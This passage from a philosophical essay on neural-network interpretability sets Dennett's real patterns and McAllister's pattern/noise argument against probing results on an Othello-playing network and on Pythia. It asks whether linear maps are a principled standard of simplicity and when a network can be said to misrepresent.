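Suppose Brown and Jones each make the same 10,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella, each is wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they are both right 9,604 times, both wrong 4 times, and disagree 392 times, with each right in half of the disagreements. Even if one of those disagreements is over Ella's suicide, which Brown predicted and Jones didn't, Dennett doesn't think Brown's interpretation has to be the better one. Jones is entitled to treat his failure as noise, just as Brown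 did when he wrongly predicted Ella's restaurant order. Dennett does think some interpretations are wrong. One sign is that their defenders need increasingly strange excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

The choice between "black and white" and "mine and yours" in Othello is much closer to the thermometer case. If *s* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and *t* is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then *s* × *t* is 1 when the disc belongs to the current player and −1 when it doesn't. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other, so the two descriptions never lead to different bets about the next move.

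Converting between the two descriptions is more complicated than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which takes only multiplication by a constant and an addition. The conversion here uses *s* × *t*, a product of two quantities that both vary, which is why the linear probe for black and white failed. Both descriptions give the same information about the game, but one is closer to the form in which the network encodes it.

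The board description and the list of heuristics can lead to different predictions. The neuron discussed earlier pushes B4 towards "yours" after a move to A4, sometimes wrongly, and later layers usually correct the error. In a position where they failed to, someone relying on the board description would expect a legal move, while someone relying on the heuristics might expect an illegal one. The two descriptions therefore differ in more than scale, as do the two sides in the disagreement about Ella.

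This isn't quite the indeterminacy Dennett had in mind, though. The list of heuristics came from examining the mechanism, and if it is complete, it should be right in most cases where the two descriptions disagree. Dennett grants that someone who looked closely enough at the details would have predicted what Ella did, but says that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance. The heuristics likewise belong to the design stance. A better parallel would be two descriptions of the network that were equally short and equally accurate but wrong about different positions. Méloux's result makes such pairs easier to imagine, but the evidence about Othello doesn't include one.

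The disagreement also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network follows the two-comparison algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. One could say that it misrepresents them. But Geiger and colleagues note that a slightly longer algorithm, with that exception written into it, matches the network perfectly. Under the longer description, the network makes no error. Misrepresentation therefore seems possible only if we prefer a simpler description that fits less well.

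They mention two possible grounds for that preference. A larger system might treat the answer as an error and correct it, making the simple algorithm an ideal that the network moves towards, or simpler algorithms might predict better in the long run. Training corrected the Othello network in roughly this way, but a finished network no longer changes when it makes an illegal move. A realist who calls that move a mistake has to appeal either to the network's history, as Shea does, or to the interpreter's preference for a short rule.

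### Who sets the standard of simplicity

McAllister would object to that preference. His argument that one can divide any data into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways carries over easily to activations, though he doesn't discuss them. The part that is noise to someone reading E6 may tell someone else about D3. In his example, astronomers studying starlight had long ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere leaves in their measurements. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines in the old measurements to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

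He argues that any test for separating real patterns from the rest must not assume in advance which structures the world contains, and must not depend on people's choices. For example, a rule that a pattern is real only if the noise is below 10% would make reality depend on a convention.

Probing can meet the condition about assumptions, because researchers who take labels from a board still treat the board as a hypothesis, and the probe can fail, as the linear probe for black and white did. The condition about choices is harder to meet, because someone has to decide that linear maps are acceptable and elaborate ones aren't, and that decision looks like another convention.

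The best defence of linear maps is that they correspond to something the network does. A layer mostly takes weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. Geiger and colleagues describe the same assumption in neuroscience as a decent heuristic. If "simple" means easy for the next layer to use, then simplicity is a relation between two parts of the network and does not depend on a researcher's preferences.

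This answers McAllister only in part. A layer also includes nonlinear steps, and several layers together can extract far more than a linear probe can. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's length, so a strictly linear test would miss part of the encoding. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a large pretrained language model, but this covers only the models researchers have examined so far. Some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, and others think they are too strict.

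Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting how well maps of each complexity match the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues did this for the Pythia model with 410 million weights at successive stages of training. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and a linear map came close only when training was complete, roughly tracking the model's own success at the task. People with different standards of simplicity will disagree about whether the untrained model carries out the algorithm, but they can agree that training reduced the complexity of the map needed to find it.

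That reduction is a fact about the network, at least relative to a given family of maps. The interpreter's preferences affect where to set the threshold for saying that a network has the algorithm. Dennett left the same kind of choice to Jones and Brown, who could agree on how many bits each pattern saved and still prefer different patterns. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to think that networks encode information linearly, but that they can't give a formal argument for it.

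A map can also be tested on new cases, but McAllister objects to this check too. He argues that a pattern that fits new data less well than old data is still there, with more noise, and that we could decide only by convention how much more noise would make it unreal. That is a fair point about whether the pattern exists in the data, but a researcher choosing a map also wants to know how far to rely on it. The nonlinear maps for Pythia failed when the names changed. The nonlinear probe for Othello was trained only on positions from legal games, yet edits based on it also worked on boards that no legal game can reach. Even without an agreed threshold, these results show that the Othello probe depends less on the cases its makers happened to choose than the Pythia maps do.
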